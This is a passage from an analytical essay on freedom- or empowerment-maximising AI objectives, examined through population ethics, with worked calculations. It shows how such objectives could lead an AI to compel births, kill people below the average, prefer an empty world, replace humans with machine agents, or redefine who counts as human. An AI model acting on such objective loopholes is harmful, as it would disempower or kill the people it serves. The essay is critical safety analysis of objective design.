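Heitzig and Potham measure everyone's chances of attaining goals on a common scale from 0 to 1, but the comparison still depends on the lists of goals, which may differ from person to person. Suppose Ada and Ben live in identical circumstances, but the AI's list divides each of Ada's goals into eight versions. She then appears to have 3 more bits of freedom than he does. With ξ = 1, the worst-off-weighted score treats her as eight times freer and gives much less weight to her losses. Using one list for everyone removes this error, but people whose aims are missing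 from the list may look more or less free than they are.

Competition between people also makes comparison harder. If two travellers could each take the last seat on a train, a simple count credits both with that option, although only one can use it. *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (Sher, 2018) treats a person's menu as a set of lotteries rather than certain outcomes, to address situations in which many people want flexibility at the same time.

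Goal-attainment power treats the seat similarly, because it averages over what other people might want. If each traveller wants the seat half the time, and a coin decides when both want it, a traveller who wants it has a 75 per cent chance of getting it. If her only other goal is staying at home, which she can always do, she has about 0.64 bits of power with ζ = 2, compared with 1 bit under a simple count.

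Whether freedom is the right thing to compare is open to dispute. *Real freedom and distributive justice* imagines a society in which everyone is equally free to live as they choose, at the highest feasible level, and asks what could be wrong with it. One possible answer is that two people may have the same options while one is in constant pain. An AI that only measures options would have no reason to help that person first, unless the pain also reduced her options. Sher holds that how a society allocates freedoms matters as much as how well it satisfies people's wants, which suggests that neither should be the only measure.

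Even people who agree to compare freedom may disagree about who has more of it. *Objective Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility (1995)* studies a similar disagreement about utility. It finds that if only levels and differences can be compared, the only way to combine conflicting comparisons that meets some mild conditions is to adopt one party's view and ignore the others. If ratios are meaningful too, the comparisons can be combined by multiplying. Ratios of freedom might be meaningful if it is measured in bits, which have a natural zero at a single option, but the designers would first have to agree on what counts as one option.

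### People whose options cost more

Even with a common scale, an AI must decide how to share resources among people who need different amounts to become equally free. In Heitzig and Potham's simplest case, the AI divides a fixed amount between two people who turn resources into bits in the same way. It generally chooses an equal split. It gives one person more only if each extra unit of resources adds more bits than the one before, by enough to outweigh the AI's aversion to inequality.

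Some people's options cost more than others'. Suppose each bit costs £10,000 for Ada, because she uses a wheelchair and needs an adapted house and vehicle, and £1,000 for Ben. Both start with 0 bits, and the AI has £110,000 to spend. I invented these prices to show how much the rules differ.

| Rule | Ada's share | Ada's bits | Ben's bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed raw count | £0 | 0 | 110 |
| Summed bits | £0 | 0 | 110 |
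| Leximin | £100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Worst-off-weighted, ξ = 1 | £97,000 | 9.7 | 13.0 |

An AI that adds up options or bits gives Ben everything because his are cheaper. Leximin makes them equally free by spending ten times as much on Ada as on Ben. The worst-off-weighted score comes close to equal freedom, but it still leaves Ben with ten times as many options because his bits cost a tenth as much. With ξ = 2, he would have only about three times as many.

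Most people would probably think that Ada deserves most of the money, since she did not choose to need a wheelchair. They might feel differently if her options cost more because she only enjoyed yachts and rare wines. An AI that tried to satisfy everyone's wants equally would have to spend a lot on someone with these tastes. Goal-attainment power largely avoids this problem, because Ada and Ben get the same score if they can attain the same goals, even if she finds most of hers dull.

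For the same reason, the AI would not neglect people who have learned to want very little. Suppose a woman grew up being told she may never leave her village, and she no longer wishes to. An AI that looked only at her wishes could conclude that she has nearly everything she wants and use its resources to help someone who wants more. If it measured what she is able to do, it could see that she has few options and give her priority. This advantage would shrink if the AI gave more weight to the goals she is likely to have, as in the compromise that Heitzig and Potham suggest, because her upbringing would then lower the value of making it possible for her to leave.

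## Births, and whether more people means more freedom

The trade-offs so far were between people who already exist. An AI that builds houses, treats infertility or runs a benefits system also affects how many people there will be, so its objective needs a rule for whether an extra person makes things better. Philosophers have mostly asked this about welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, but their answers can be restated in terms of freedom.

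### Total, average and critical level

*Population Ethics*, an introductory article on utilitarian approaches to the subject, gives a formula for each of the main views, using N for the number of people and Q for their average welfare.

- *Total view*: the value of a population is N × Q. A hundred people at welfare level 10 are as good as two hundred at level 5.
- *Average view*: the value is Q, however many people there are.
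- *Critical-level view*: the value is N × (Q − α), where α is a level that a new life must exceed to improve the world.

Replacing welfare with bits of choice turns these into three aggregation rules. In the example of Ada, Ben and Cara, the birth of a child with 2 bits raised the total and lowered the average. If α is 3 bits, the birth also lowers the critical-level score from 5 to 4, so an AI using that rule would rank the outcome without the birth higher.

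Heitzig and Potham's worst-off-weighted score works like a critical-level view with the critical level at infinity. The AI minimises the sum of 2^(−ξI), and every new person increases that sum, however free she is. This follows from their axiom of disempowerment focus. If adding an all-powerful person leaves the score unchanged, then adding anyone less free must lower it. With ξ = 1, the child's birth lowers P from 0.68 to 0.19. A child with a billion options would lower it only slightly, but the AI would still favour her birth only if it increased other people's freedom enough. Heitzig and Potham do not discuss this consequence.

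### The repugnant conclusion for choice

The best-known objection to the total view, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that it implies the repugnant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) gives his original formulation: for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. This follows because, on the total view, enough small amounts of welfare add up to more than any given sum.

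The same thing happens with choice. Ten billion people with 20 bits each have 200 billion bits in total. A world of 201 billion prisoners like Ada, with 1 bit each, has more. If the AI adds up the number of options instead, it takes about 5.2 quadrillion prisoners to outrank the free population. Measuring choice in bits gave Ada more weight against Cara, but it also lets a much smaller population of prisoners outrank a free one.

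Defenders of the total view reply that people have poor intuitions about very large numbers, and the same reply can be made about options. They also argue that a person whose life is barely worth living still has a reason to be glad she exists. This second argument doesn't work for choice, because 0 bits is the point at which a person has no choice, not the point at which her life stops being worth living. A monk who has vowed to follow a fixed routine may be very glad to be alive, while someone with a million options and untreatable pain may wish she had never been born. An AI that added up bits could fill the world with people who regretted their existence, as long as each of them could choose between two things. The repugnant conclusion therefore seems harder to accept for choice than for welfare.

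The average view avoids this problem but has serious problems of its own. It implies that a world containing one prisoner with 1 bit would improve if the AI created a million more prisoners with 1.1 bits each. It also leads to what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add a few people with terrible lives than many people with good ones. Suppose 100 people have 20 bits each. Adding ten people with 15 bits each lowers the average to 19.5, but adding one person with no choice at all lowers it only to 19.8.

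A critical level causes similar trouble. If α is 3 bits, adding one person with 0 bits lowers the score by 3, while adding five people with 2 bits each lowers it by 5. Under the worst-off-weighted score with ξ = 1, creating one person who has no choice about anything scores higher than creating 1,048,577 people with a million options each.

### Dividing 1,000 units among more people

These comparisons assume that the AI can choose any population, but a real AI would have limited resources. The following model is an illustration and comes from no published source. An AI divides 1,000 units of resources equally among n people, each of whom needs at least one unit to live. In one version, a person has as many options as she has units. In the other, her options double with each unit, so one unit gives 2 options and two units give 4. The table shows the population with the highest score.

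| What the AI maximises | If options equal units | If options double with each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Summed raw count | Any number of people: always 1,000 options | 1 person with 2^1000 options |
| Summed bits | 368 people with 1.44 bits each | Any number of people: always 1,000 bits |
| Average bits | 1 person with 9.97 bits | 1 person with 1,000 bits |
| Summed bits above a critical level of 3 | 46 people with 4.44 bits each | 1 person with 1,000 bits |
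| Worst-off-weighted score, ξ = 1 | 1 person with 9.97 bits | 1 person with 1,000 bits |

When options equal units, each person has 1,000/n options. The summed raw count is n times this, or 1,000, so a birth only divides the same options among more people. The sum of bits is

n × log2(1,000/n)

A new person adds her own bits but leaves fewer options for everyone else. One person has about 10 bits, 100 people have 332 between them, and 1,000 people have none, because each has only one option. The total peaks at 531 bits with 368 people, which is 1,000/e, rounded (e is about 2.718).

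At the peak, each person has about 2.7 units, whatever the size of the stock. If the AI found another 1,000 units, its best choice would be to double the population, and nobody would be freer than before. A critical level does make people freer, because each bit added to it halves the best population and so doubles each person's share.

The average is highest with one person because each additional person reduces everyone's share. Under the worst-off-weighted score, the AI minimises n × n/1,000, where n is the number of people, so it also does best with one person.

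If options double with each unit, a person's bits equal her units. Heitzig and Potham consider a relationship like this plausible when people can pay others to make independent choices in their favour. The sum of bits is then n × 1,000/n, which is 1,000 for any population. The raw count of options is by far the highest when one person has everything. She has 2^1000 options, a number with 302 digits, while two people with half each have only 2^500 apiece. With a critical level of 3, the score is 1,000 − 3n, so one person is best again.

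Small changes in how a designer models bare survival could greatly change an AI's ideal population. Suppose that in the doubling version a person's first unit only keeps her alive, with one option, and the doubling starts with the second. The sum of bits becomes 1,000 − n, so the AI would prefer a population of one, whereas before it was indifferent to the number of people. In the other version, suppose each unit gives eight options instead of one. The sum of bits then keeps rising with population up to the limit of 1,000 people, who have 3 bits each.

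The model also leaves out everything that people do for one another. Ord (2014) argues in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?* that population ethicists often consider the costs of population growth but ignore its benefits, including information goods such as inventions, which many people can use at once. Suppose that useful inventions grew in proportion to the population and made each unit of resources proportionally more useful. Doubling the population would halve each person's share of resources but double what she could do with each unit, so nobody would lose options. The average would not depend on n, and an AI that maximised the sum of bits would make the population as large as possible. Under the worst-off-weighted score, a population of one would still be best, because each additional person adds to the sum that the AI minimises.

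The dispute between these rules might matter less in practice. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* considers whether, given the facts, every view recommends the same climate policy. The rules might likewise give an AI the same answer about a cheap medicine that gave existing people more options and had no effect on births. But they give different answers about how many people should share a limited stock of resources.

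### Allowing, encouraging and compelling births

An AI could raise the number of births by treating infertility, which gives would-be parents an option they lacked. It could also offer free childcare, which people can decline, although childless people lose some options if they have to pay for it. An AI that adds up everyone's freedom scores has two reasons to do these things, because the parents gain options and the child's own options add to the total.

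The AI could also campaign intensively for large families without recording any loss of freedom. A couple it persuades to have a third child could still have refused, so they have as many options as before. Persuasion doesn't change their goal-attainment power either, because that measure ignores which goals people actually have.

Compulsory parenthood removes the option of not having the child. But if the AI adds up people's scores, the child's options can outweigh that loss. For example, suppose two parents each have 20 bits a year, and compulsory parenthood leaves them with no choice about anything for 20 years. Their child has 0 bits until she is 20, and then 20 bits a year for 60 years. If each successive year counts for 0.99 times as much as the last, the parents lose 728 bits in total and the child gains 741. An AI that summed either bits or raw counts of options would compel the birth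 if nobody else lost by it. Most parents lose far fewer than all of their choices by raising a child, so the margin would usually be much larger.

Under these rules, the AI would look for willing parents first, since the same child born to willing parents gives a higher total. If there were not enough volunteers, it would turn to compulsion.

An AI that maximised the average would have the opposite incentive whenever it expected a child to have fewer options than the average person. It would discourage births in poor families and encourage them in rich ones. A critical level would similarly lead the AI to discourage the births of children it expected to fall below that level.

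The worst-off-weighted score discourages births even more strongly, because a newborn baby can do very little. With ξ = 1, a baby who has 1 bit in her first year adds a half to the sum that the AI minimises, as much as 524,288 people with 20 bits each. Suppose that being free to have a child doubles each parent's options, from 19 bits to 20. Counting only that year, the AI would leave them free only if the chance of a birth was below one in 262,144. A couple who wanted a baby would have a much higher chance, so the AI would stop them unless it expected the child to bring large gains to others later.

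This score also gives very unequal protection against compelled births. Suppose an ageing village needs more young workers, so a birth would make the other villagers freer. If a woman's only decision is whether to have a child, taking it away adds a half to the sum, so her last bit has the special protection that Heitzig and Potham intended. If she has 20 bits and this decision is one of them, taking it away adds about a millionth. Having other choices probably wouldn't make the loss seem 500,000 times smaller to her.

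### Neutrality about new people

Someone might object that the child in these examples should not count before she exists. *Population Ethics* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Applied to choice, this would mean favouring making people free while being neutral about creating people who would be free.

The idea behind the slogan is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. If a possible child never exists, that is worse for nobody, so nobody is wronged. An AI that followed this principle would have no reason to compel a birth for the child's sake, or to prevent one because the child would be poor. This fits the way many people think about having children, and it avoids the worst results in the previous calculations.

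The intuition of neutrality is hard to turn into a consistent ranking, however. *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome, 1996) examines the difficulties and considers whether average, critical-level or relativist versions of utilitarianism can accommodate the intuition. For example, suppose a couple could have no child, a child with 5 bits, or the same child with 15 bits. If neutral means "equally good", having the child is as good as having no child, whether she has 5 bits or 15. It follows that 5 bits are as good for her as 15, which is plainly false.

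One response is that the outcomes with and without the child are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. *Population Ethics* describes critical-range theories, which treat adding a life this way if its welfare falls within a certain range. This removes the contradiction, because having a child with 15 bits can be better than having a child with 5, even though neither is comparable to having no child.

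But incomparability can hide a harm to someone who already exists. Suppose Ada has 10 bits, and the AI could bring about any of these outcomes:

| Outcome | Ada's bits | Child's bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | No child |
| B | 10 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 15 |

C is better than B, because the child gains far more than Ada loses. By neutrality, B is not worse than A. So C cannot be worse than A either, because then B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A. But C differs from A only in that Ada has lost half her options and a child has been born, and under neutrality the birth should not count. An AI that was neutral about births would then have no objection to taking options from Ada whenever it also arranged for the birth of a child with enough options.

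Full neutrality also makes it acceptable to create people who will never have any choice. Most people would object to breeding slaves, and many would say that adding a life of unrelenting suffering makes the world worse, even if adding a very happy life would not make it better. A designer who measured welfare could apply this asymmetry to lives with welfare below zero. Bits are never negative in Heitzig and Potham's full theory, so a designer using it would have to choose a number of options below which creating someone is wrong.

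The principle that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone also doesn't handle changes in who is born. Suppose an AI could delay births in a poor town until it had built good schools. Different children would be born after the delay, so no child would be better off because of it. The principle therefore gives the AI no reason to wait for the children's sake. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It would affect almost everything a powerful AI did, since even small changes in people's lives alter when they have children and with whom.

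### Impossibility theorems

The trouble that each view runs into is not just a failure to find the right formula. In his doctoral thesis, Arrhenius (2000) proposed a number of weak and appealing conditions for a theory of population and proved that no theory can meet all of them. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (2016), gives much shorter proofs of six such theorems. The second needs only three conditions, which are easy to restate for choice:

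- *Egalitarian Dominance*: of two populations of the same size in which everyone is equally free, the one whose members have more bits is better.
- *Dominance Addition*: giving everyone more bits and adding new people who have some choice does not make things worse.
- *Inequality Aversion*: for any group of freer people, there is some number of less free people large enough that bringing everyone to a given level in between would be at least as good.

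Suppose 1,000 people have 20 bits of choice each, or about a million options. Dominance Addition implies that giving them 21 bits each and adding many new people with 1 bit each would be no worse. Inequality Aversion implies that, if there are enough new people, giving everyone 2 bits would be at least as good as that. Egalitarian Dominance implies that giving everyone 3 bits, or eight options, would be better still. So a big enough population with eight options each is better than 1,000 people with a million options each, which is the repugnant conclusion for choice. If the AI sums bits, 19,000 new people are enough for the argument to work.

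None of this involves pleasure, pain or lives not worth living, so the theorem's logic applies unchanged to choice. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) likewise hold, in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, that the problem is not confined to total utilitarians or to people who think that only welfare matters.

An AI that adds up bits or raw counts satisfies all three conditions and accepts the conclusion. The other rules avoid it by violating Dominance Addition. With the worst-off-weighted score and ξ = 1, raising 1,000 people from 20 bits to 21 lowers the sum that the AI minimises by less than 0.0005, while adding one person with 1 bit raises it by 0.5. The AI would therefore reject doubling the options of everyone alive if this also led to the birth of one person as unfree as Ada.

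The first theorem replaces Dominance Addition and Inequality Aversion with a condition called *Quantity*, under which having more people can make up for a small drop in everyone's level. Repeating this exchange many times turns a very free population into a larger one whose members are barely free. Thomas notes that the exchange is plausible only if each drop is small. If freedom is measured by counting options, it is doubtful that drops near the bottom of the scale are small. Going from 1,000,000 options to 999,999 is trivial, but going from three to two removes a third of a person's options. Someone could therefore accept the exchange for people with plenty of choice and reject it for people with almost none. This way of avoiding the conclusion is less convincing if freedom is measured by goal-attainment power, because a person's chances of success can fall by tiny amounts even when she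 has only two goals.

The other four theorems depend on lives with negative welfare. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, uses them to strengthen the argument against philosophers who accept the repugnant conclusion. He describes a "very repugnant conclusion", in which a population of people with excellent lives is worse than one where some suffer terribly and a vast number have lives barely worth living. He argues that avoiding a closely related conclusion requires giving up another very plausible condition. Thomas found a mistake in the proof, but showed that a slightly weaker version of the result holds.

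Most of the theorems assume that making happy people happier can compensate for someone else's negative welfare. Simon Knutsson rejects this assumption. He thinks such trades are immoral, so a good theory should not have to permit them. His objection does not directly apply to the choice version of the second theorem, because nobody in it is below zero.

A designer can bring the negative cases back by subtracting a critical level, α, from each person's score. If α is 3 bits, people with less than 3 bits lower the total, as suffering lowers total welfare. A million people with 20 bits each then score 17 million, and a million people with no choice at all score minus 3 million. But adding more than 20 million people with 4 bits each to the second population raises its score above the first's.

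### What the theorems mean for an AI's objective

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that these results are a practical problem for machines. A system that allocates doctors' time and medical budgets already trades off people's lifespans, quality of life and fertility, even if nobody designed it to answer questions in population ethics. Eckersley expects similar conflicts for goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and suggests that the known theorems mostly concern wellbeing because researchers have studied its mathematics for much longer. The second theorem also has a version for choice, which supports that guess.

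He recommends that the AI's objective itself be uncertain. He doesn't think learning from human feedback solves the problem, because if people's judgements conflict in the way the theorems describe, an AI that turns them into a single complete ranking must still violate some of those judgements. He also doesn't think designers should pick a condition to give up while there is so little agreement about which one should go.

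One way to do this is to leave some comparisons undecided, though Eckersley proves that one undecided comparison is never enough. Suppose the AI accepted every step in the argument above but left undecided whether the huge population with 3 bits each was better than the original 1,000 people. The steps together already imply that it is better, so the AI would have to leave at least one of them undecided as well.

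Another way is to give each comparison a probability. The second theorem involves four judgements that cannot all be true: its three steps, and the judgement that the free population is at least as good as the huge one. Any complete ranking violates at least one of them, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement has a 25 per cent or greater chance of being violated. In a cycle of n judgements, at least one has a chance of 1/n or more.

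Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AIs with completely certain, open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, and that AIs with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only agents who threaten a wide range of goals. He proves neither claim. The first needs some qualification for an AI whose objective is other people's power. But the calculations about compelled births show that such an AI could still take a great deal of choice away from particular people.

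Eckersley's strategies for an AI that must decide while uncertain include doing nothing, choosing at random, asking for human supervision and looking harder for an action that is clearly better. For births, asking the would-be parents seems the most attractive, since it leaves the decision with the people whose lives it changes most. But it gives the AI less guidance about other work that indirectly affects births. For example, a town where the AI builds family houses will probably have more children than one where it builds studio flats, even if every couple decides for themselves.

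## Removing people, and the score of an empty world

In the earlier examples of killing, the AI got something for other people, such as resources or the lives of five patients. But an AI's score may also rise after a death that helps nobody, if the person who died is no longer counted. Poverty measures have the same problem. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, point out that all the commonly used measures fall when a poor person dies. Since poor people tend to die younger than rich people, their early deaths can make a country look less poor.

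### People below the average

An AI that maximises average bits can raise its score by removing anyone below the average, as it could with Ada. Kanbur and Mukherjee quote the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that average utilitarianism can't avoid recommending the death of everyone below the mean.

Each round of killing also puts new people below the average. Suppose twenty people have 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 bits. The average is 10.5, and killing everyone below it raises it to 15.5. The next three rounds raise it to 18, 19 and 19.5, and the fifth leaves only the freest person. The AI then stops, because killing that person would make the average zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

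This example assumes that the deaths don't affect the survivors. In reality, the freest person would lose most of her options without farmers, doctors and friends, so the AI would have a reason to keep useful people alive. It would have no such reason to spare a sick man with few options if nobody depended on him.

The result also depends on who is included in the average. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that, when the population unaffected by a decision is large enough, the average view ranks outcomes like a critical-level view, with the critical level at that population's average. For example, suppose an AI runs an island of 1,000 people with 10 bits each, while eight billion people elsewhere average 12. If the AI averages over the islanders, it gains nothing by killing some of them, since they are all equally free. If it averages over the world, every islander lowers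 the average, so killing them all would raise the score.

Keeping the dead on the list at 0 bits removes this incentive. Ada's death would then lower the average from 4.67 bits to 4.33. An AI that sums bits gets the same total whether or not the dead stay on the list, because each of them adds 0 bits.

### A score that is highest with nobody alive

The worst-off-weighted score gives a more extreme result if only the living count. For n people with I bits each, it is

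P = −log2 (n × 2^(−ξI)) = ξI − log2 n

Killing half the population adds one bit to P. With ξ = 1, an AI would gain the same amount by doubling everyone's options. With ξ = 2, doubling everyone's options adds two bits, but killing half the population still adds one.

Removing a person raises the score, however free she is, as long as the others lose nothing. For Ada, Ben and Cara, P is 0.676. Removing Ada raises it to 2.99, and removing even Cara, who has 1,024 options, raises it slightly, to 0.678. If only Cara is left, P is 10. If she dies too, the sum inside the logarithm is zero and P is infinite.

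Heitzig and Potham's theory assumes a fixed set of humans, and they name population ethics as an open issue. The extension to a changing population and the calculations based on it do not come from any published source. The calculations show what could happen if a programmer used the formula and removed people from the list as they died, which would be an easy mistake to make.

The result follows from disempowerment focus, the axiom that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. As with births, this axiom means that each person with finite power lowers the score, so the only way to remove every such deduction is to have no people.

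The axiom is sensible for preventing disempowerment, its original purpose. *An Aspect of Variable Population Poverty Comparisons* (Hassoun, 2014) defends a similar requirement, that poverty should not fall merely because a rich person joins the population. But a measure of poverty only describes the extent of a problem, so a world without people has no poverty, even though few would call that world a success.

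In 2025 Heitzig and Potham wrote that issues of population ethics might arise "just like with any other alignment approach". This is generally true, but not every objective gives an AI a reason to empty the world. If an AI sums bits, for example, an empty world scores zero, the worst possible result.

People's dependence on one another offers some protection. If a woman and her four closest relatives have 20 bits each, and her death would take away a quarter of each relative's options, killing her lowers the score. Killing all five together may still raise it, because no relative is left to lose options. The same is true of humanity as a whole, so an AI might have a strong reason to kill everyone at once even if it has little reason to kill individuals.

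The infinite score of an empty world adds only a finite amount to the long-term score, because the AI adds up the years before it takes the final logarithm. Suppose 8.2 billion people have 20 bits each, the population stays constant, and each year counts for 0.99 times as much as the last. With ξ and the parameters for time and uncertainty all at 1, the total the AI tries to minimise is about 782,000. If everyone dies after the first year, the total falls to about 7,820, which raises the long-term score by 6.6 bits. To gain as much without killing anyone, the AI would have to multiply everybody's options by 100.

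Philosophers raise a similar objection to negative utilitarianism, which aims to minimise suffering. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) reports that the most common argument against this view is that it would oblige someone to kill everyone if she could. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) tries to avoid this implication by basing the theory on needs instead of pleasure and pain. A designer could try something similar by counting each living person's need to stay alive, so that a death always lowers the score.

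### Keeping the dead on the list

The simplest way to do this is to list everyone alive when the AI starts and give them 0 bits after they die. Each death then counts against the AI, as in the earlier calculations, and killing everyone gives the worst possible score.

Kanbur and Mukherjee repair poverty measures in much the same way. They call the choice of whom to include "deeply normative", and ask whether deaths from poverty in the Middle Ages should still count today. They suggest including everyone who would be alive now if they had lived to about 80. In a simple society, one rich person lives for 80 years and one poor person for 40, and someone with the same income replaces each of them when they die. At any moment, half of the living are poor. Including the poor person who died at 40 and would otherwise still be alive raises the share to two thirds.

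These economists also have to decide what income to assign to the dead. *Premature mortality and poverty measurement in an OLG economy*, which uses a model of overlapping generations, mentions two possibilities, the income they had when they were alive or a lower one, because dying early is a major deprivation. The choice would be critical for an AI, because if a dead person kept the 20 bits she had in life, killing her would not lower the AI's score.

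A score of 0 bits avoids this, but gives the AI no reason to keep alive a prisoner who has only one option. A seminar abstract from the Tinbergen Institute describes a poverty measure that assumes someone who died early is not better off than a poor person, which still allows the two to be equally badly off. A designer could instead give the dead −1 bit. With ξ = 1, a dead person would then add 2 to the sum and the prisoner would add 1, so his death would lower the score.

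The main objection to a list of people alive at the start is that it leaves out everyone born later. The AI would be neutral about a child's birth, but it would treat her as a bystander once she was born. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager and treats her colleagues' lost flexibility as part of the environment. It proves that bystanders lose influence overall if the assistant chooses such trade-offs often enough that their losses outweigh their accidental gains. An AI might likewise take a whole generation's land and freedom to keep the people on the list a little freer.

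Everyone on the list would eventually die unless the AI found a way to keep them alive. Once all 8.2 billion names were at 0 bits, P would stay at −32.9 whatever the AI did, so the AI would have no reason to help or spare any living person.

The seemingly obvious correction of adding each child to the list at birth and never removing anyone gives the AI a strong reason to prevent births. A woman who lives for 80 years with 20 bits adds almost nothing to the sum while she is alive, but she adds 1 every year after her death, which comes to about 45 after discounting. If she is never born, she adds nothing.

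Following Kanbur and Mukherjee, the AI could drop the dead from the list once they would have been 80. Their version also leaves out living people over 80, so an AI that used it would ignore them. If the AI instead counted people over 80 until they died, it would again gain from their deaths. An 85-year-old with 2 bits would add a quarter to the sum each year, and killing her would remove that quarter.

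The dead can also drop out of the score if the AI's model of the world stops. Heitzig and Potham apply disempowerment focus to time as well, so adding a final moment at which everyone is all-powerful changes nothing. Adding a moment at which people have only ordinary power therefore lowers the long-term score, just as adding an ordinary person lowers P. If a programmer ends the simulation when the last person dies, each dead person is counted only once. Suppose people would otherwise live another 40 years, until the model stops anyway. With ξ and the parameters for time and uncertainty all at 1, the AI would prefer to kill them immediately if they had fewer than about 33 options a year. To prevent this, the designer has to keep the model running and keep counting the dead.

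### Listing everyone who might live

A designer who wants to include future generations could list everyone who might ever live, giving each person 0 bits before birth and after death. Killing would still lower the score, but an unborn child would count as much as a dead adult. The table shows P with ξ = 1, starting from 1,000 people with 20 bits each. The third list includes another 1,000 possible people, and the changes have no side effects on anyone's options.

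| Outcome | Only the living count | Those alive at the start count | Everyone who might live counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.034 | 10.034 | −9.966 |
| Everyone's options double | 11.034 | 11.034 | −9.966 |
| One person dies | 10.036 | −0.001 | −9.967 |
| A child is born who will have 20 bits | 10.033 | 10.034 | −9.964 |
| Everyone dies | Infinite | −9.966 | −10.966 |

The formula therefore favours eliminating people with the first list and protecting them with the second. With the third, it favours births, almost regardless of the effect on the living. Doubling everyone's options raises the score by less than a thousandth of a bit, because the unborn make up nearly all of the sum. One birth lowers the sum by almost 1. All the living together contribute less than 1 until there are about a million of them, so in any smaller population an AI would choose one birth over making everyone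 else all-powerful.

The AI would also accept terrible losses to bring about a birth. If a woman with 20 bits lost every choice for the rest of her life, the birth of one child who will live as long and have as many options as she would have had would exactly offset the loss, leaving aside the child's early years. If she could have two such children, the AI would force her to have them, even at the loss of all her choices.

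It is strange to treat a child who is never conceived like a prisoner, since there is nobody to be deprived of options. It is also unclear how long the list of possible people should be, since a couple could conceive any of an enormous number of genetically different children. If the list is infinite, the sum is infinite too, and no action improves it. If the list is finite but extremely long, a single life changes P so little that an AI that only leans towards high-scoring actions would choose almost at random.

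A list of everyone who *will* live avoids inventing people, but the AI's actions determine who is on it. If the AI prevents a birth, the child is never on the list and nobody's score falls. An AI that also gave the dead 0 bits would have a reason not to kill, but it could still raise its score by preventing births until humanity died out.

The preference for births doesn't really depend on imaginary people, however. A designer could count only the living and give each of them a fixed bonus of 1, so that the AI maximises the sum of

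1 − 2^(−ξI)

This ranks outcomes exactly as a finite list of possible people does, at least when the outcomes are certain. The designer would have to give up disempowerment focus, since an all-powerful extra person would now add 1. The final logarithm would also have to go. When the number of people is fixed, the bonus doesn't affect the ranking. Disempowerment focus sets the bonus to zero, which is why a formula designed for a fixed population has such drastic consequences when the population can change.

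A smaller bonus works like a critical level. If it is 1/8 and ξ = 1, people with more than 3 bits raise the score and people with fewer lower it, so the AI would again gain by removing Ada. With a bonus of 1, nobody lowers the score, but each person can add at most 1. If ξ = 1, a prisoner with 1 bit already adds a half, so two billion such prisoners score higher than one billion people with a million options each. This is a version of the repugnant conclusion that needs only twice as many people.

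*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) shows that a ranking can avoid both conclusions while satisfying standard axioms. It concludes that this is not an acceptable solution, because the impossibility returns with some other axioms or with more natural versions of the two conclusions. A designer who found a better bonus would probably still have to accept some result that most people reject.

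### Replacing people with other agents

So far, only humans' options have counted. The essay *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* proposes a wider goal, the long-term "diversity of states in the universe". A commenter on it suggests empowering any agent in the world, weighted by the evidence that it is an agent. This would protect animals, and the designer would not have to define "human", but it would also let an AI replace people with beings that have more options.

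Suppose the resources that support one person with 20 bits could instead run a machine agent with 30. An AI that sums bits gains 10 by replacing the person with the machine. The replacement also raises the worst-off-weighted score if only the living count, although removing both would raise it more. If the score counts all possible agents, the replacement still raises it, but by less than a millionth, because the person's loss and the machine's gain are each nearly 1. Only counting a fixed list of those alive at the start prevents the replacement, because the person's death then lowers the score and the new machine adds nothing.

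Utilitarians face a similar problem. Knutsson imagines someone who could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, whose total wellbeing would be slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right. Many people see this as a strong reason to doubt that ethics consists of producing the greatest total of happiness or choice. Even if the new beings' lives matter as much as human lives, as a defender might argue, it doesn't follow that anyone may kill existing people to make room for them.

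Weighting agents by the evidence for their agency could make matters worse. A newborn baby, a sleeping adult and a woman with advanced dementia may show less sign of pursuing goals than a chess program. If the AI gave them less weight, it would offer the least protection to people who are least able to protect themselves.

Diversity isn't clearly a safer objective, because the essay doesn't show that the most diverse universe would include humans. Its arguments are good ones against hasty destruction. It argues that the AI should consider the very long term and avoid actions that destroy more states than they create, and that it should be slow to interfere with ecosystems, because they produce things that can only appear at their own pace. It also defends a person's freedom to do something that looks suboptimal, such as going to live in the mountains. But by the essay's own account, a cat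 is closer to a dog than to a chair, and humans are presumably closer still to one another. An AI might therefore get more diversity from a few thousand humans and billions of engineered creatures than from billions of humans.

### Who counts as human

Restricting the list to humans rules out openly replacing people with other beings, but it requires a definition of "human", which Heitzig and Potham also leave open. Under the worst-off-weighted score with only the living counted, classifying someone as not human raises the score exactly as much as killing her. An AI that could influence the definition would gain by narrowing it, for instance by not counting babies until they could talk. If the list includes everyone who might live, the AI would gain by widening the definition instead. Classifying a simple robot with 1 bit as a newly born human would subtract a half from the sum, and the AI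 could do this as often as it liked.

If the AI uses a list of those alive at the start, the definition of who counts matters most when the list is made. If the list includes frozen embryos, each has 0 bits and adds 1 to the sum, the same as a dead person. The AI would then have a strong reason to have every embryo implanted, which would bring back the compelled births that the list seemed to rule out. If the list excludes embryos, the AI ignores them even when their parents' choice has already made a birth likely.

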